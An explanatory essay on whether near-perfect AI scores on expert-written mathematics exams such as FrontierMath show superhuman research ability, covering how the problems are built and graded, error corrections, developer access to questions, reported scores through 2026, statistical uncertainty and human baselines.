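# Does a near-perfect score on expert-written mathematics exams show superhuman research ability, and what would that mean for the theoretical sciences?

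## What is the claim, and what must a reader know to judge it?

Developers of AI systems measure mathematical ability with closed-answer benchmarks, which are exams with a fixed set of questions whose writers already know the answers. The hardest well-known one is FrontierMath, which the research organisation Epoch AI assembled from original problems by expert mathematicians. Its problems range from upper-undergraduate questions (Tier 1) to short research projects (Tier 4). Some forecasters have argued that a system that answers nearly every question on such an exam would be at least as able as a research mathematician. They add that it would then become far easier to automate the theoretical sciences, by which they mean fields that advance mainly by reasoning and calculation, such as mathematics, theoretical computer science and theoretical physics.

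### Questions with answers and questions without

An older exam called MATH supplies a small example of an exam question, which the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* reprints. The candidate must find all values of p such that, for every q > 0,

3(pq² + p²q + 3q² + 3pq) / (p + q) > 2p²q,

and must give the answer as an interval. The bracket factors as q(p + q)(p + 3), so the left side shrinks to 3q(p + 3). Dividing by q leaves 3(p + 3) > 2p², which holds exactly when p lies between −3/2 and 3. Negative values of p drop out for a separate reason: at q = −p the fraction has a zero underneath. The answer is therefore [0, 3), meaning 0 is in and 3 is out. A grading program compares that string with the stored one and ignores the reasoning. Someone who tried p = 0, 1, 2, 2.9 and 3 on a calculator and guessed the pattern would get the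 same mark as someone who factored the bracket.

A proof is a series of steps, each following from what came before, that together cover every case. For example, the sum of two odd numbers is always even, because 2a + 1 and 2b + 1 add up to 2(a + b + 1). This covers infinitely many pairs, which checking examples cannot do. Checking examples can also mislead, since n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39 but equals 41 × 41 at n = 40. Mathematicians mostly write informal proofs, in ordinary language for other mathematicians. A formal proof uses a language in which a computer can check every step.

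A conjecture is a precise statement that someone has proposed as true but nobody has proved. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (for example, 28 = 11 + 17). "Open problem" is a broader term for any mathematical question that nobody is known to have answered, whether or not anyone has a guess. One open problem is whether an odd number can equal the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 does (6 = 1 + 2 + 3).

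Anyone attempting the MATH question knows in advance that it has an answer, that the answer is an interval, that somebody has already found it, and that school algebra is enough. Mathematicians working on Goldbach's conjecture have no such assurance, because the conjecture might be false or the tools to prove it might not exist yet. A large part of research is finding a different question that current methods can answer and that is still worth settling. In 1973, for example, Chen Jingrun published a proof of a weaker form of the conjecture, that every sufficiently large even number is the sum of a prime and a number with at most two prime factors. Mathematicians also invent definitions, break long arguments into small auxiliary theorems (lemmas), and persuade their colleagues that their results are right and matter.

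People argued over this gap before FrontierMath existed, using the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for secondary-school students, as the example. In the discussion under *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, one commenter said olympiad problems are much closer to research than to school mathematics. A former member of the South Korean team partly agreed, but pointed out that the setters intend olympiad problems to be solvable. This is also true of every exam with an answer key, however hard it is.

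An exam reaches saturation when the best systems score so near the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) counts an exam as saturated if the leading models (five, by default) have statistically indistinguishable scores and those scores approach the highest achievable in practice. If the leading scores are indistinguishable but well below that ceiling, the paper calls the exam stagnated instead. MATH was close to saturation by 2024, when OpenAI's o1 model scored 94.8%. A score at the ceiling shows only a minimum level of ability. A good schoolteacher and a winner of the Fields Medal, perhaps the most prestigious prize in mathematics, might both get full marks on MATH, and their marks would not show the difference in their ability.

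### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the route from a near-perfect score to a transformed theoretical science has four steps:

1. The exam's questions demand the abilities that research demands.
2. A near-perfect score shows those abilities and not something else.
3. Those abilities are enough to surpass the best mathematicians at research.
4. A shortage of those abilities is what holds the theoretical sciences back.

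Premise 1 is about the questions and premise 2 is about whoever answers them, and when a machine takes the exam, one can be true without the other. A problem may demand ingenuity from any human who tries it, while a machine gets the answer by recall, by enormous calculation or by a lucky guess at the pattern. This is a question of what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability that people take it to measure. Epoch AI, which made the exam, qualifies premise 1 in *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* with the caveat that the questions do not directly represent mathematical research.

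An early example shows how easily a score can mislead even people close to the exam. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* describes its writer's alarm when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25% on FrontierMath. The writer consulted Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, who was also shocked and expected o3 to win an easy gold medal at the olympiad. The writer later concluded that they had read too much into the score. One such episode proves little about exams in general, but the mistake was to infer performance on one kind of set question from performance on another, and inferring research ability from set questions is a larger step.

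Premise 3 requires distinguishing superhuman problem solving from superhuman research ability. The first means settling precisely stated questions better than the best mathematicians can. The second means doing their whole job better than they do, including choosing the questions, building theory and explaining. An exam could at most test problem solving directly.

Premise 4 is about what the theoretical sciences lack, not about exams, and informed people disagree about it. One commenter, replying to a forecast of superhuman mathematical AI, had the impression from some mathematicians that the big bottleneck is coming up with new ideas about what to prove, more than proving them. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, suggested otherwise to Epoch AI. He predicted that if routine proofs took little effort, researchers could scan a million possible statements, see which are true and draw conclusions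 from the pattern, as experimental scientists do. In his view, mathematics is almost wholly theoretical today "only for technological reasons". If Tao is right, the apparent shortage of ideas is partly due to the scarcity of proofs, which already limits the questions people think of asking.

The first half of the claim, about ability, needs premises 1, 2 and 3, though a weaker version of premise 3 is enough to show that a system matches an ordinary research mathematician. The second half, about the theoretical sciences, needs premises 1, 2 and 4. It doesn't need premise 3, because thousands of inexpensive copies of a system no better than a competent young researcher might relieve a shortage of proofs. A machine might also outdo every living mathematician while some part of theoretical physics made no progress because it lacked measurements.

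### What "superhuman" can mean

"Superhuman" can mean at least three things. A system may be better than one expert in that expert's own field, better than all experts together, or only as good as experts but much faster or cheaper. People who use the word loosely switch between these meanings, even though the same exam result can support one and contradict another.

To get a human baseline on FrontierMath, Epoch AI gave 23 of the problems to eight teams of strong undergraduates and subject experts. OpenAI's o4-mini-medium solved 22% of them, more than the average team's 19% but less than the 35% that were solved by at least one team. Neither comparison is quite fair. The average comes from teams that each lacked an expert in some of the fields covered, and the combined figure gives humans eight attempts at each problem while the model gets one.

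A system could also beat every living individual on total score through breadth, without doing anything that the right specialist could not do. The software firm Galois, in *o3, Frontier Math, and the Future of Mathematics*, judged it unlikely that any single person could solve every problem in FrontierMath's Tiers 2 and 3, because each needs extensive specialist knowledge, but held that no problem on the exam requires truly superhuman ability. The number of attempts also affects the comparison with individuals. When a model writes several solutions and submits the best, Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* likens this to several students working separately, then meeting and handing in one script.

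An exam with an answer key also can't easily show that a model is better than all experts combined, because at least one human already knew the answer to each question. Scientific American reported that mathematicians have talked about an eventual "tier five" of questions that even the best of them could not solve. Those questions would be open problems, so nobody could write the answer key in advance.

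Two more exact definitions of "superhuman" recur in the debate. The first is from *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* (2025) by Jacob Hilton, who works on theoretical AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Hilton calls a system "vastly superhuman" if, roughly, a user can give it a mathematics problem and receive a formal proof or disproof within a couple of hours, provided that a human mathematician could have found an informal version in about ten years. At 2,000 working hours a year, ten years is 20,000 hours, so finishing in two hours is a ten-thousandfold speed-up. Hilton thought such a system would upend the formal sciences. His definition requires superhuman speed across all of mathematics, but only human-quality work. A system could meet it without solving problems that would take a mathematician fifty years,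 and a person would still supply the problems.

The second definition comes from *Superhuman mathematical problem solving before 2030, assuming no AGI yet?*, a prediction market, where people bet on how a question will turn out. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is loosely AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work; if it comes first, the bets are void.) The definition requires AI that can solve any problem that fits on a sheet of paper and that a team of Fields medallists could solve. The AI must also beat the best humans on cost and speed. The definition explicitly excludes research taste, the sense of which questions are worth pursuing, because the system has to excel at answering questions, "not asking them". Full marks on FrontierMath and every other mathematics exam are also required, but they are not enough to meet the definition, even though it covers only problem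 solving.

A rival market, Manifold's *Will AI be better every human at proving Math theorems*, uses open conjectures instead of exams. Its test is whether a publicly available system, working alone, is more likely than a human mathematician without AI to settle a typical nontrivial open conjecture in a fixed time. This may be the easiest of the three tests to pass, because a mathematician's chance of settling such a conjecture within, say, a year is tiny, and the system's chance only has to be slightly higher.

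Jacob Tsimerman made a much broader prediction in July 2026, just after receiving a Fields Medal and announcing that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. He told Understanding AI he was confident that AI would very shortly be "robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do". This covers mathematicians' whole job, including research, so it is a prediction of superhuman research ability.

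### The dispute on the Effective Altruism Forum

The disagreement over what FrontierMath can show was clear in late 2025 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. In *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) complained that optimism about AI rests on "contrived, abstract benchmarks with poor construct validity". Three days later, Bouchard added that the complaint had conflated construct validity with criterion validity, which is how well a test score tracks some outcome outside the test. For a mathematics exam, the obvious outcome is new mathematics that other mathematicians want to read.

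In an exchange with Bouchard on the forum, another member asked whether a score of 40% on Tier 4, where the best score was then 18%, would be evidence that genuine AI contributions to research mathematics were at most six or seven years off. The member also suggested reasons why it might not be. The problems might not need real creativity, models might have trained on the answers, or 40% might be too low and the bar should be 90%.

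Bouchard saw little connection between the exam and research. Language models had scored above 100 on IQ tests for years and still could not do most of what people with such scores can do. GPT-4 had passed a series of written tests in 2023, and Bouchard knew of no notable idea, both new and correct, that a language model had produced since then in any academic field. Bouchard allowed that humans might well need creativity to solve FrontierMath problems, but they also need it to play grandmaster chess, which computers play without it.

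The other member answered that the IQ comparison fails because the tests were designed differently. Designers of IQ tests look for items that correlate with intellectual performance among humans, whereas FrontierMath's makers claimed that research mathematicians had written its problems to resemble the building blocks of their own work. The member was ready to reconsider if mathematicians said otherwise. The member also argued that mathematics suits the question-and-answer format unusually well, since real research questions often take the form "prove X", and that Bouchard's reasoning, taken to its conclusion, would rule out any evidence that a machine was approaching an ability until it had that ability.

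I think most readers would agree that the defender of FrontierMath has the stronger argument about IQ tests, because nobody designed them to resemble a job.

The chess comparison is harder to dismiss. Even if premise 1 is true, and the questions call on a researcher's abilities when a human answers them, the comparison casts doubt on premise 2, that a machine's score reveals the same abilities. Showing that the problems closely resemble research would not remove that doubt. Bouchard's other example, that demand for human translators kept growing after language models had learned to translate, is about what happens to a profession, so it is little evidence of whether an ability carries over from test to work.

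The two also disagreed less than their tone suggests. The defender claimed only that a high score should raise one's estimate of a model's research ability by a fair amount, not that it would be equivalent to that ability. The defender expected models to saturate Tier 4 in about five years, and expected AI proofs good enough for credible mid-ranking journals to come later, six to nine years out. Bouchard allowed that language models might become an excellent tool for mathematics, as AlphaFold did for predicting the shapes of proteins, but declined to put a probability on it. The defender also asked whether anyone could design an exam that stops short of "produce a novel important proof" but on which progress would still be decent evidence that such proofs were coming, and how it would differ from FrontierMath Tier 4. That question got no direct answer.

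## How is an expert-written mathematics exam for AI built, and what does it test?

Olympiad setters usually want a problem that requires a new idea, little work once the idea is found, and no advanced mathematics. The olympiad grader Evan Chen, writing as vEnhance (2024) in *FrontierMath*, explains that FrontierMath keeps the first requirement and reverses the other two. An AI system, unlike a contestant with pencil and paper, can run programs and consult the literature, so FrontierMath problems can also require heavy calculation and obscure specialist knowledge.

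### Writing the problems

A mathematician submits each problem, and other experts vet it. The problems range from undergraduate questions, through exploratory problems that would suit an advanced graduate student, to the research-level problems of Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the harder ones take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that Tier 4 problems can take weeks.

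The problems take a long time to write. Olli Jaerviniemi spent 20 to 30 hours on one of the public samples, trying variations that didn't work, checking his answer, writing up a solution and working on making the answer hard to guess. The website systems-analysis.ru describes the vetting as blind peer review.

For Tier 4, Epoch AI used a language model to help select problems. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* reports that authors earned $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini could not solve. Contributors signed a nondisclosure agreement and discussed problems only on the messaging app Signal, because a language model might scan ordinary email and learn the questions. In May 2025, 30 mathematicians met in Berkeley for a weekend to finish the set and came up with ten problems that the model could not solve.

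Paying for questions that a model fails affects what Tier 4 measures. Ken Ono, a judge at the meeting, watched o4-mini take about ten minutes to solve a question he considered a good doctoral problem. Under the rules, such a question earned nothing, while one on which the model merely slipped could earn the full reward. This selection guarantees that the tier was hard for one model in 2025, but its difficulty for people rests on the question writers' judgement.

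### An answer that a program can check

The answer to every FrontierMath problem is a definite mathematical object, often a whole number and sometimes a formula or a matrix. Epoch AI lets the model reason at length and run Python programs for up to 30 seconds each. The model then submits a small Python function that takes no input and returns the answer. A correct answer scores 1, and a wrong or missing one scores 0. The prompt asks the model to explain its reasoning before submitting, but the explanation earns no marks. Each attempt is limited to 1,000,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and the model must submit an answer once it has used 660,000.

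vEnhance notes that when an olympiad problem has an answer at all, it is typically easy to guess and hard to prove. This is fine in an olympiad because a human grader reads the proof. FrontierMath replaces the proof with a computation, as programming contests do. The solver has to understand the mathematics well enough to devise an algorithm that produces the answer.

This only works if the problem is "guess-proof". According to systems-analysis.ru, someone who skips the mathematics should have less than about a 1% chance of guessing the answer. A yes-or-no question fails because a guess is right half the time, which rules out most theorems as mathematicians publish them. To test a theorem, an author has to find a number that is very hard to compute without it. Problems also fail if a solver can work out a few small cases and extend the pattern, and vEnhance thought the organisers were "pretty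 ruthless" about rejecting those.

### A sample problem taken apart

Jaerviniemi's public problem is about remainders. Multiplying repeatedly by 2 and keeping only the remainder on division by the prime 7 gives 2, 4, 1. The sequence reaches 1 at the third step, so 2 has order 3 modulo 7. The powers of 3 give 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1, so 3 has order 6, the largest possible for that prime. In 1927 Emil Artin conjectured how often a fixed number has the largest possible order as the prime varies. The problem uses orders to define a set of primes, and the solver must find the proportion of all primes that belong to it, to six digits.

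The problem requires the theory of how orders behave across the primes. The main insight is to turn the proportion into an expression that a computer can evaluate accurately. Jaerviniemi, who has published on related questions, calls this insight "pretty routine" for a specialist and attributes most of the difficulty to the careful calculation that remains. He thinks the problem would have taken him about five hours if he had been seeing it for the first time, and that hardly anyone could solve it within two.

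Counting primes doesn't give enough digits to solve the problem. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Jaerviniemi quotes, had GPT-4o run a count with almost no thought of his own and got the first three digits. If primes fall in or out of the set roughly like coin tosses, the error after counting n of them shrinks like 1/√n, so three more digits take about a million times as many primes. Litt wondered how many other problems could be solved by simulation. Jaerviniemi replied that simulation had not solved this one, since the answer needs six digits and the exam limits computing time.

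Litt also remarked that proving the answer correct would be harder than finding it, and Jaerviniemi's reply does not address this. As on MATH, a solver can get full marks without knowing why the answer is right, here by reaching the expression through analogy or a plausible assumption.

Contributors also report that the problems are uneven. In a reply to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, Jaerviniemi said he had treated the need for guess-proof answers as a critical constraint, whereas Litt had written that he never fully internalised it. The problems also differ in how much depth or breadth of skill they require, and Jaerviniemi found it hard to say what a score of 30%, 60% or 85% would mean. He says some need more insight than the ones he wrote, but that all are shallow by the standards of mathematics because an expert can finish them in hours or days.

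The post's author had helped select problems for contests with numerical answers, and had found it surprisingly hard to make them creative. He suspected that many FrontierMath problems also lacked creativity, though he couldn't see the private problems and inferred this from a model's uneven results. The unevenness matters less when a score is near-perfect, because the system must have answered the deep problems as well as the shallow ones.

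### Exams that grade the proof

Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) argue in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* that marking only answers inflates models' scores and conflicts with the standards of mathematics, where a faulty argument is still faulty if it reaches the correct number.

Another way to grade an exam is to read the argument. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) contains 77 research-level problems that ask for a proof. Each problem's author marks the proofs from 0 (no progress) to 3 (complete), without knowing which model wrote them. Many of the problems also have short-answer follow-up questions, which a program marks.

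The published example, a problem about stable graphs, shows what the short answers miss. A stable graph is a connected diagram of points joined by lines, where a line may loop back to its own point. Each point carries a whole number, 0 or more, and a point with 0 needs at least three line-ends. The genus of the diagram is the sum of those numbers plus the number of independent loops. The solver must find a formula for N, the number of different stable graphs with exactly three lines, for every genus g from 2 upwards, and then answer follow-up questions by giving N for g = 3, 8 and 10,000.

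Three lines can join points into a connected diagram in eleven ways, and for each shape the solver counts the ways to assign numbers to the points. One shape is a chain of four points. It has no loops, so the four numbers must add up to g, and no point has three line-ends, so each number must be positive. For g = 8 there are 35 such sequences. A chain read backwards is the same chain, and 3 of the 35 are their own reverse, so the chain contributes (35 + 3)/2 = 19 graphs. Adding the counts for all eleven shapes gives 9 graphs for g = 3 and 114 for g = 8.

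The shape with a single point and three loops doesn't exist when g = 2, because its loops alone contribute 3 to the genus. A solver could easily overlook this and count 3 graphs at g = 2 instead of 2, but would still answer all three follow-up questions correctly, because they all have g of at least 3. Someone reading the proof could notice the mistake.

The human graders also took completeness into account. Grok-4 and GPT-5 were the only models to get far with the problem. One gave a closed formula and earned 3. The other earned 2 for a brief sketch and a formula that still required adding up g terms, although a computer can easily do that for g = 10,000.

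Across the 45 problems with marks for both the short answer and the proof, Schmitt and colleagues found a correlation of 0.51 between the two marks. The short answers therefore account for roughly a quarter of the variation in the proof marks (0.51² ≈ 0.26). Some of the rest is probably noise, since a four-point scale is coarse and different judges marking the same proof agreed only about 90% of the time. Even so, a correct short answer is a fairly weak sign that the proof is good.

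The models' mistakes were often hard to spot. A typical faulty proof contained one false step, stated confidently as a well-known result, that made the problem much easier. Different models sometimes produced the same false step independently, so agreement between them was weak evidence that a proof was correct.

Another advantage of grading proofs is that nobody needs to know the answer beforehand. Of the 77 problems, 23 are open research questions according to the mathematicians who wrote them. Schmitt and colleagues also accept problems whether or not a model can solve them, which the bounty scheme for Tier 4 does not do. The disadvantage is that dozens of specialists have to grade every new model's proofs, whereas FrontierMath can test a model without a mathematician reading its answers. When the specialists no longer have time, Schmitt and colleagues estimate the missing marks statistically.

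### Secrecy, errors and ownership

Epoch AI keeps all but twelve of the problems private so that models cannot learn the answers from the internet before the exam. It argues that this also makes it reasonable to let models search the web during the exam, because they can find relevant papers but not the problems themselves.

Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions in mathematics and many other subjects, is a more open alternative. Its questions also have short final answers, but they are crowdsourced, and Schmitt and colleagues warn that the exam's openness lets questions leak into training data. They also mention reports of substantial errors, citing an audit by the research organisation FutureHouse that judged about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers likely wrong. The audit doesn't provide direct evidence about the mathematics questions.

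Because the problems are kept secret, few people can check them, and even the public ones got little scrutiny. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* pointed out a faulty formula in Jaerviniemi's sample problem that made the question meaningless as written. The problem had been public for four months, and apparently nobody had reported the error. Jaerviniemi corrected it, though he had heard that models were getting close to the right answer anyway, presumably by working out what he meant. In the same discussion, Epoch AI's Elliot Glazer doubted whether the privacy was worth the trouble. He suggested that future projects might collect about 30 new problems a month, test every model on them at once and then publish them.

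More faults surfaced in January 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that one Tier 4 problem had a faulty grader and another had a faulty statement. The printed version of a third problem, a public sample, differed from the question its author had intended, and several models had answered the printed version correctly. In May, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and human reviewers then went through them.

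The corrected version came out on 12 June 2026. Epoch AI said in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that it had addressed "small but critical errors" in 42% of the original 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. The exam now has 338 problems, 295 in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4. Tier 4, the hardest, lost 7 of its 50 problems, while the other three tiers together lost 5 of 300. The corrections raised models' scores. They also mean that for a year and a half the answer key of the best-known exam in the field was wrong or unusable for a large share of its questions.

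OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, has access to much more of the exam than the public does. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owns the 300 problems that became Tiers 1–3. OpenAI has the statements and solutions to these problems, except for 50 for which it has only the statements. It also has 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, with their solutions, while Epoch AI withholds the other 20.

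Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that OpenAI was involved. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this, and did so only around the announcement of the o3 model, after the exam was public. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, most contributors had believed that only Epoch AI would use their work. OpenAI had verbally agreed with Epoch AI not to train models on the problems.

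A developer can benefit from such access without training on the answers. It can try several versions of a model or its tools and keep whichever scores best on the exam, thereby fitting its system to these problems. Jaerviniemi thought OpenAI was probably doing this at least indirectly. Withholding only the solutions, as with the 50 problems in the lower tiers, stops a model from memorising the official answers, but the developer can still practise on the questions. The 20 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI has never received are a cleaner test, but there are so few that each is worth five percentage points.

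## What have AI systems and human mathematicians scored?

The best AI scores on FrontierMath rose from near zero to nearly full marks in 22 months. At its launch in November 2024, the best models solved under 2% of the problems, according to *Riemann-Bench* (Garre, Knutsen and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a rival exam. When Tier 4 followed in July 2025, the best score on it was about 5%, according to the article *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* [The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen! GPT-6 Astra clears FrontierMath Tier 4] (henry, 2026).

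In the first half of 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. A Google system scored 48% in May, according to *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026). The latest figures come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September announcement of its new flagship model.

| Published | System | Questions | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
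| November 2024 | Best models at launch | Original exam | under 2% | Garre and colleagues |
| July 2025 | Best model at launch of Tier 4 | Tier 4, version 1 | about 5% | henry |
| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | Tier 4, version 1 | 13% (6 of 48) | Epoch AI |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Tier 4, version 1 | 19% (9 of 48) | Epoch AI |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4, version 1 | 38% (18 of 48) | Epoch AI |
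| May 2026 | Google's AI co-mathematician | Tier 4, version 1 | 48% (23 of 48) | Zheng and colleagues |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Tier 4, version 2 | 83% (34 of 41) | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Tier 4, version 2 | 88% (36 of 41) | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Tier 4, version 2 | 97.6% (40 of 41) | OpenAI |

Later in September, according to henry, Astra also solved the one Tier 4 problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. OpenAI has since released newer models. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives results for office work, law and coding, but none for a mathematics exam.

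### How much of the rise came from repaired questions

In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed 7, which left 41 private problems instead of 48. This raised scores but left rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch AI's posts. The rise in the table from 48% to the 80s therefore reflects both better models and the revised problem set. The other comparisons are unaffected, because models climbed from 5% to 48% on the faulty version and the three September scores all refer to the same 41 questions.

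In a smaller correction in January 2026, Epoch AI fixed a faulty grader for one problem and the misstated wording of another. GPT-5.2 Pro had already solved the first problem, and it solved the second when given the correct statement. Those two problems, out of 48, were worth about four percentage points to its score, without any change to the model.

The larger repair in June plausibly accounts for between 8 and 31 points of the 50-point rise from 48% to 97.6%, depending on how the faulty problems affected the earlier score. Google's system solved 23 of the original 48 problems. If it failed all seven of the problems that were later removed, its score without them would be 23 of 41, or 56%. If it also failed all 12 of the problems that were later corrected, and only because they were faulty, then it solved 23 of the 29 sound problems, or 79%. At the same rate, it would also score 79% on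 the corrected exam. On these assumptions, at least 18 points of the rise are left to be explained by better models and better ways of running them.

### One model, two scores

A model's score also depends on elicitation, which means the tools, prompts, number of attempts and computing time that a tester gives it to bring out its best performance. Elicitation can matter as much as the choice of model. In early 2025 OpenAI reported 32% on FrontierMath for o3-mini, a small reasoning model. Epoch AI tested the public version and got 11%.

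The two tests differed in several ways. According to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, OpenAI probably reported results from its best internal version, which the public could not use. In the same discussion, Epoch AI's Elliot Glazer said that OpenAI's model had far more time to reason than users could get, and that it often used the extra time to catch and fix its own mistakes. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI may also have used a more powerful scaffold (the software that runs a model's tools and feeds back the results) and a different set of questions, since OpenAI used an earlier collection of 180 problems and Epoch AI a later one of 290.

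The 32% score is still valid. Unlike the 11% score, it measures what the developer could get out of the model with few limits on cost. The higher score is arguably the relevant one for a forecaster who wants to know whether machines can do something at all, but someone deciding whether to buy access would want the lower one.

Epoch AI has also changed its own test conditions. In November 2025 it raised the token limit for each model tenfold, because models were increasingly running out, and it retested only some of them. Technical failures also affect scores. Three of Gemini 3 Pro's 48 attempts on Tier 4 failed because of connection errors with Google's service, even after at least ten retries each, and Epoch AI marked all three wrong. Connection errors affected 8 of 48 attempts by Grok 4, which scored 2%.

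The same model can solve different problems on a second attempt. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro twice on the 48 problems in Tier 4, once through the ordinary web application and once with Epoch's usual scaffold. The model solved six problems (13%) in each run, but only four of them both times, for a total of eight different problems. The 13% score therefore doesn't represent a fixed set of six problems that the model can solve.

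Google's 48% came from a still more elaborate system, which Zheng and colleagues built from standard Gemini models without any special training. A coordinating program splits a project into parallel streams of work and assigns them to other programs, which search the literature, write code, attempt proofs and review each other's results. Because the score reflects the whole system, its lead over GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% doesn't show that Google had the better model. OpenAI's September figures need similar caution, because OpenAI reports each model's highest score at any effort setting and tested its own models in its research environment or through its paid interface.

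OpenAI's access to many of the problems could also have inflated its models' scores. If it had, the models should do worse on the problems that Epoch AI withholds. On Tier 4, however, Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the withheld problems (11 of 20) and 25% of the others (7 of 28). On Tiers 1–3, OpenAI has every problem but lacks some of the solutions. The model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. Neither difference was statistically significant. Astra missed only one of 41 problems, so it missed at most one withheld problem. If Epoch AI kept those problems from OpenAI through the June revision, access to the others can't explain Astra's score.

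### How sure is 97.6%?

Forty correct answers out of 41 is 97.6%, but with so few questions, the score on another 41 of the same kind might have been different. A confidence interval describes this uncertainty as the range of underlying success rates that fit the observed score reasonably well.

The textbook formula for a 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. Here the margin is 1.96 × √(0.976 × 0.024/41), or about 0.047, so the interval would run from 92.8% to 102.3%. Scores can't exceed 100%, so the formula evidently fails for a score this close to the maximum.

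A better method, due to the statistician Edwin Wilson, includes every success rate p that lies within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of the observed score. For p = 0.874, the allowed distance is 1.96 × √(0.874 × 0.126/41), or about 0.102. The observed score of 0.976 is also about 0.102 away, so 87.4% is the lowest rate included. The highest is 99.6%, which makes the 95% interval roughly 87% to 99.6%. A model that would fail one such problem in eight could still have matched Astra's score with a bit of luck.

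By the usual statistical standards, the exam no longer separates its two best models, Astra and Claude Fable 5. Astra missed one of the 41 problems and Fable missed five. If Fable also missed the problem Astra missed, there are four problems that only Astra solved and none that only Fable solved. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, one time in eight. If the failures didn't overlap, the chance is about one in five.

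The interval also assumes that the 41 problems resemble a random sample from a larger set. That set can only contain questions of the same kind, with answers their writers already know. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, reports that Astra scored 3% on 68 open problems left by Paul Erdős.

### Forty people at MIT

The human figures come from a single contest at MIT in 2025 and are much rougher than the machine scores. About forty people took part, including some with doctorates and some undergraduates with very strong competition records. Epoch AI sorted them into eight teams of four or five and gave each team 4.5 hours for 23 questions. Teams could search the internet and write programs, but they could not use generative AI or ask anyone outside the team. The top three teams won prizes of $400 to $1,000, and everyone else got $150.

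Seven of the questions were general ones that a bright undergraduate could follow. The other sixteen were advanced questions in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory, chosen to suit the experts who had signed up. Teams earned two points for each correct advanced answer, one for each correct general answer, and one more for each area in which they solved something. This encouraged teams to spread their effort across areas, not just to solve as many problems as possible, although Epoch AI then compared everyone on the share of problems solved.

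Individual teams solved between three and six problems (19% on average), and o4-mini-medium solved five (22%). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five. At least one team solved each of those five, as well as three others, for a total of eight (35%).

The contest was harder than the full exam because 70% of its questions came from Tier 3, compared with 40% of the full exam at the time. To adjust for this, Epoch AI weighted the success rate in each tier by that tier's share of the full exam. This raised the team average to about 30% and the combined score to 52%. Epoch AI chose somewhere between 30% and 50% as the most informative human baseline.

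Epoch AI doubted its own adjustment, with good reason. The same weighting gives o4-mini about 37% on the full exam, but the model actually scored 19%. The contest's easier questions may have been easy even for their tiers. If the adjustment inflated the human scores in the same proportion, they would fall from 30% and 52% to about 15% and 27%. The contest also had only three Tier 2 questions, which the weighting counts as 40% of the exam, so each one moves the estimate by 13 points.

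The time limit, however, favoured the model. A team of five had 22.5 person-hours for 23 questions, or just under one person-hour per question, while a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours. Participants who answered a survey afterwards had spent an average of about 40 minutes on their favourite problem. The model took 5 to 20 minutes per problem. Epoch AI thought it very possible that people would do substantially better with more time, and cited related work on machine learning tasks in which people keep improving after AI systems level off.

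The contest suggests only that, in 2025, a small reasoning model was about level with a strong human team that was rushed and not fully staffed. It covered just the first three tiers, so it gives no human score for Tier 4. No Tier 4 equivalent of the 19% or the 35% exists to compare with Astra's 97.6%.

### What breadth does to the comparison

FrontierMath covers most of modern mathematics, and no mathematician keeps up with current work in all of it. Epoch AI chose its contest questions partly to reduce this handicap, but none of the eight teams had an expert in each of the four advanced areas. When o4-mini was scoring 19%, Epoch AI thought AI systems were very likely already superhuman on the full exam, if reasoning wasn't separated from knowledge.

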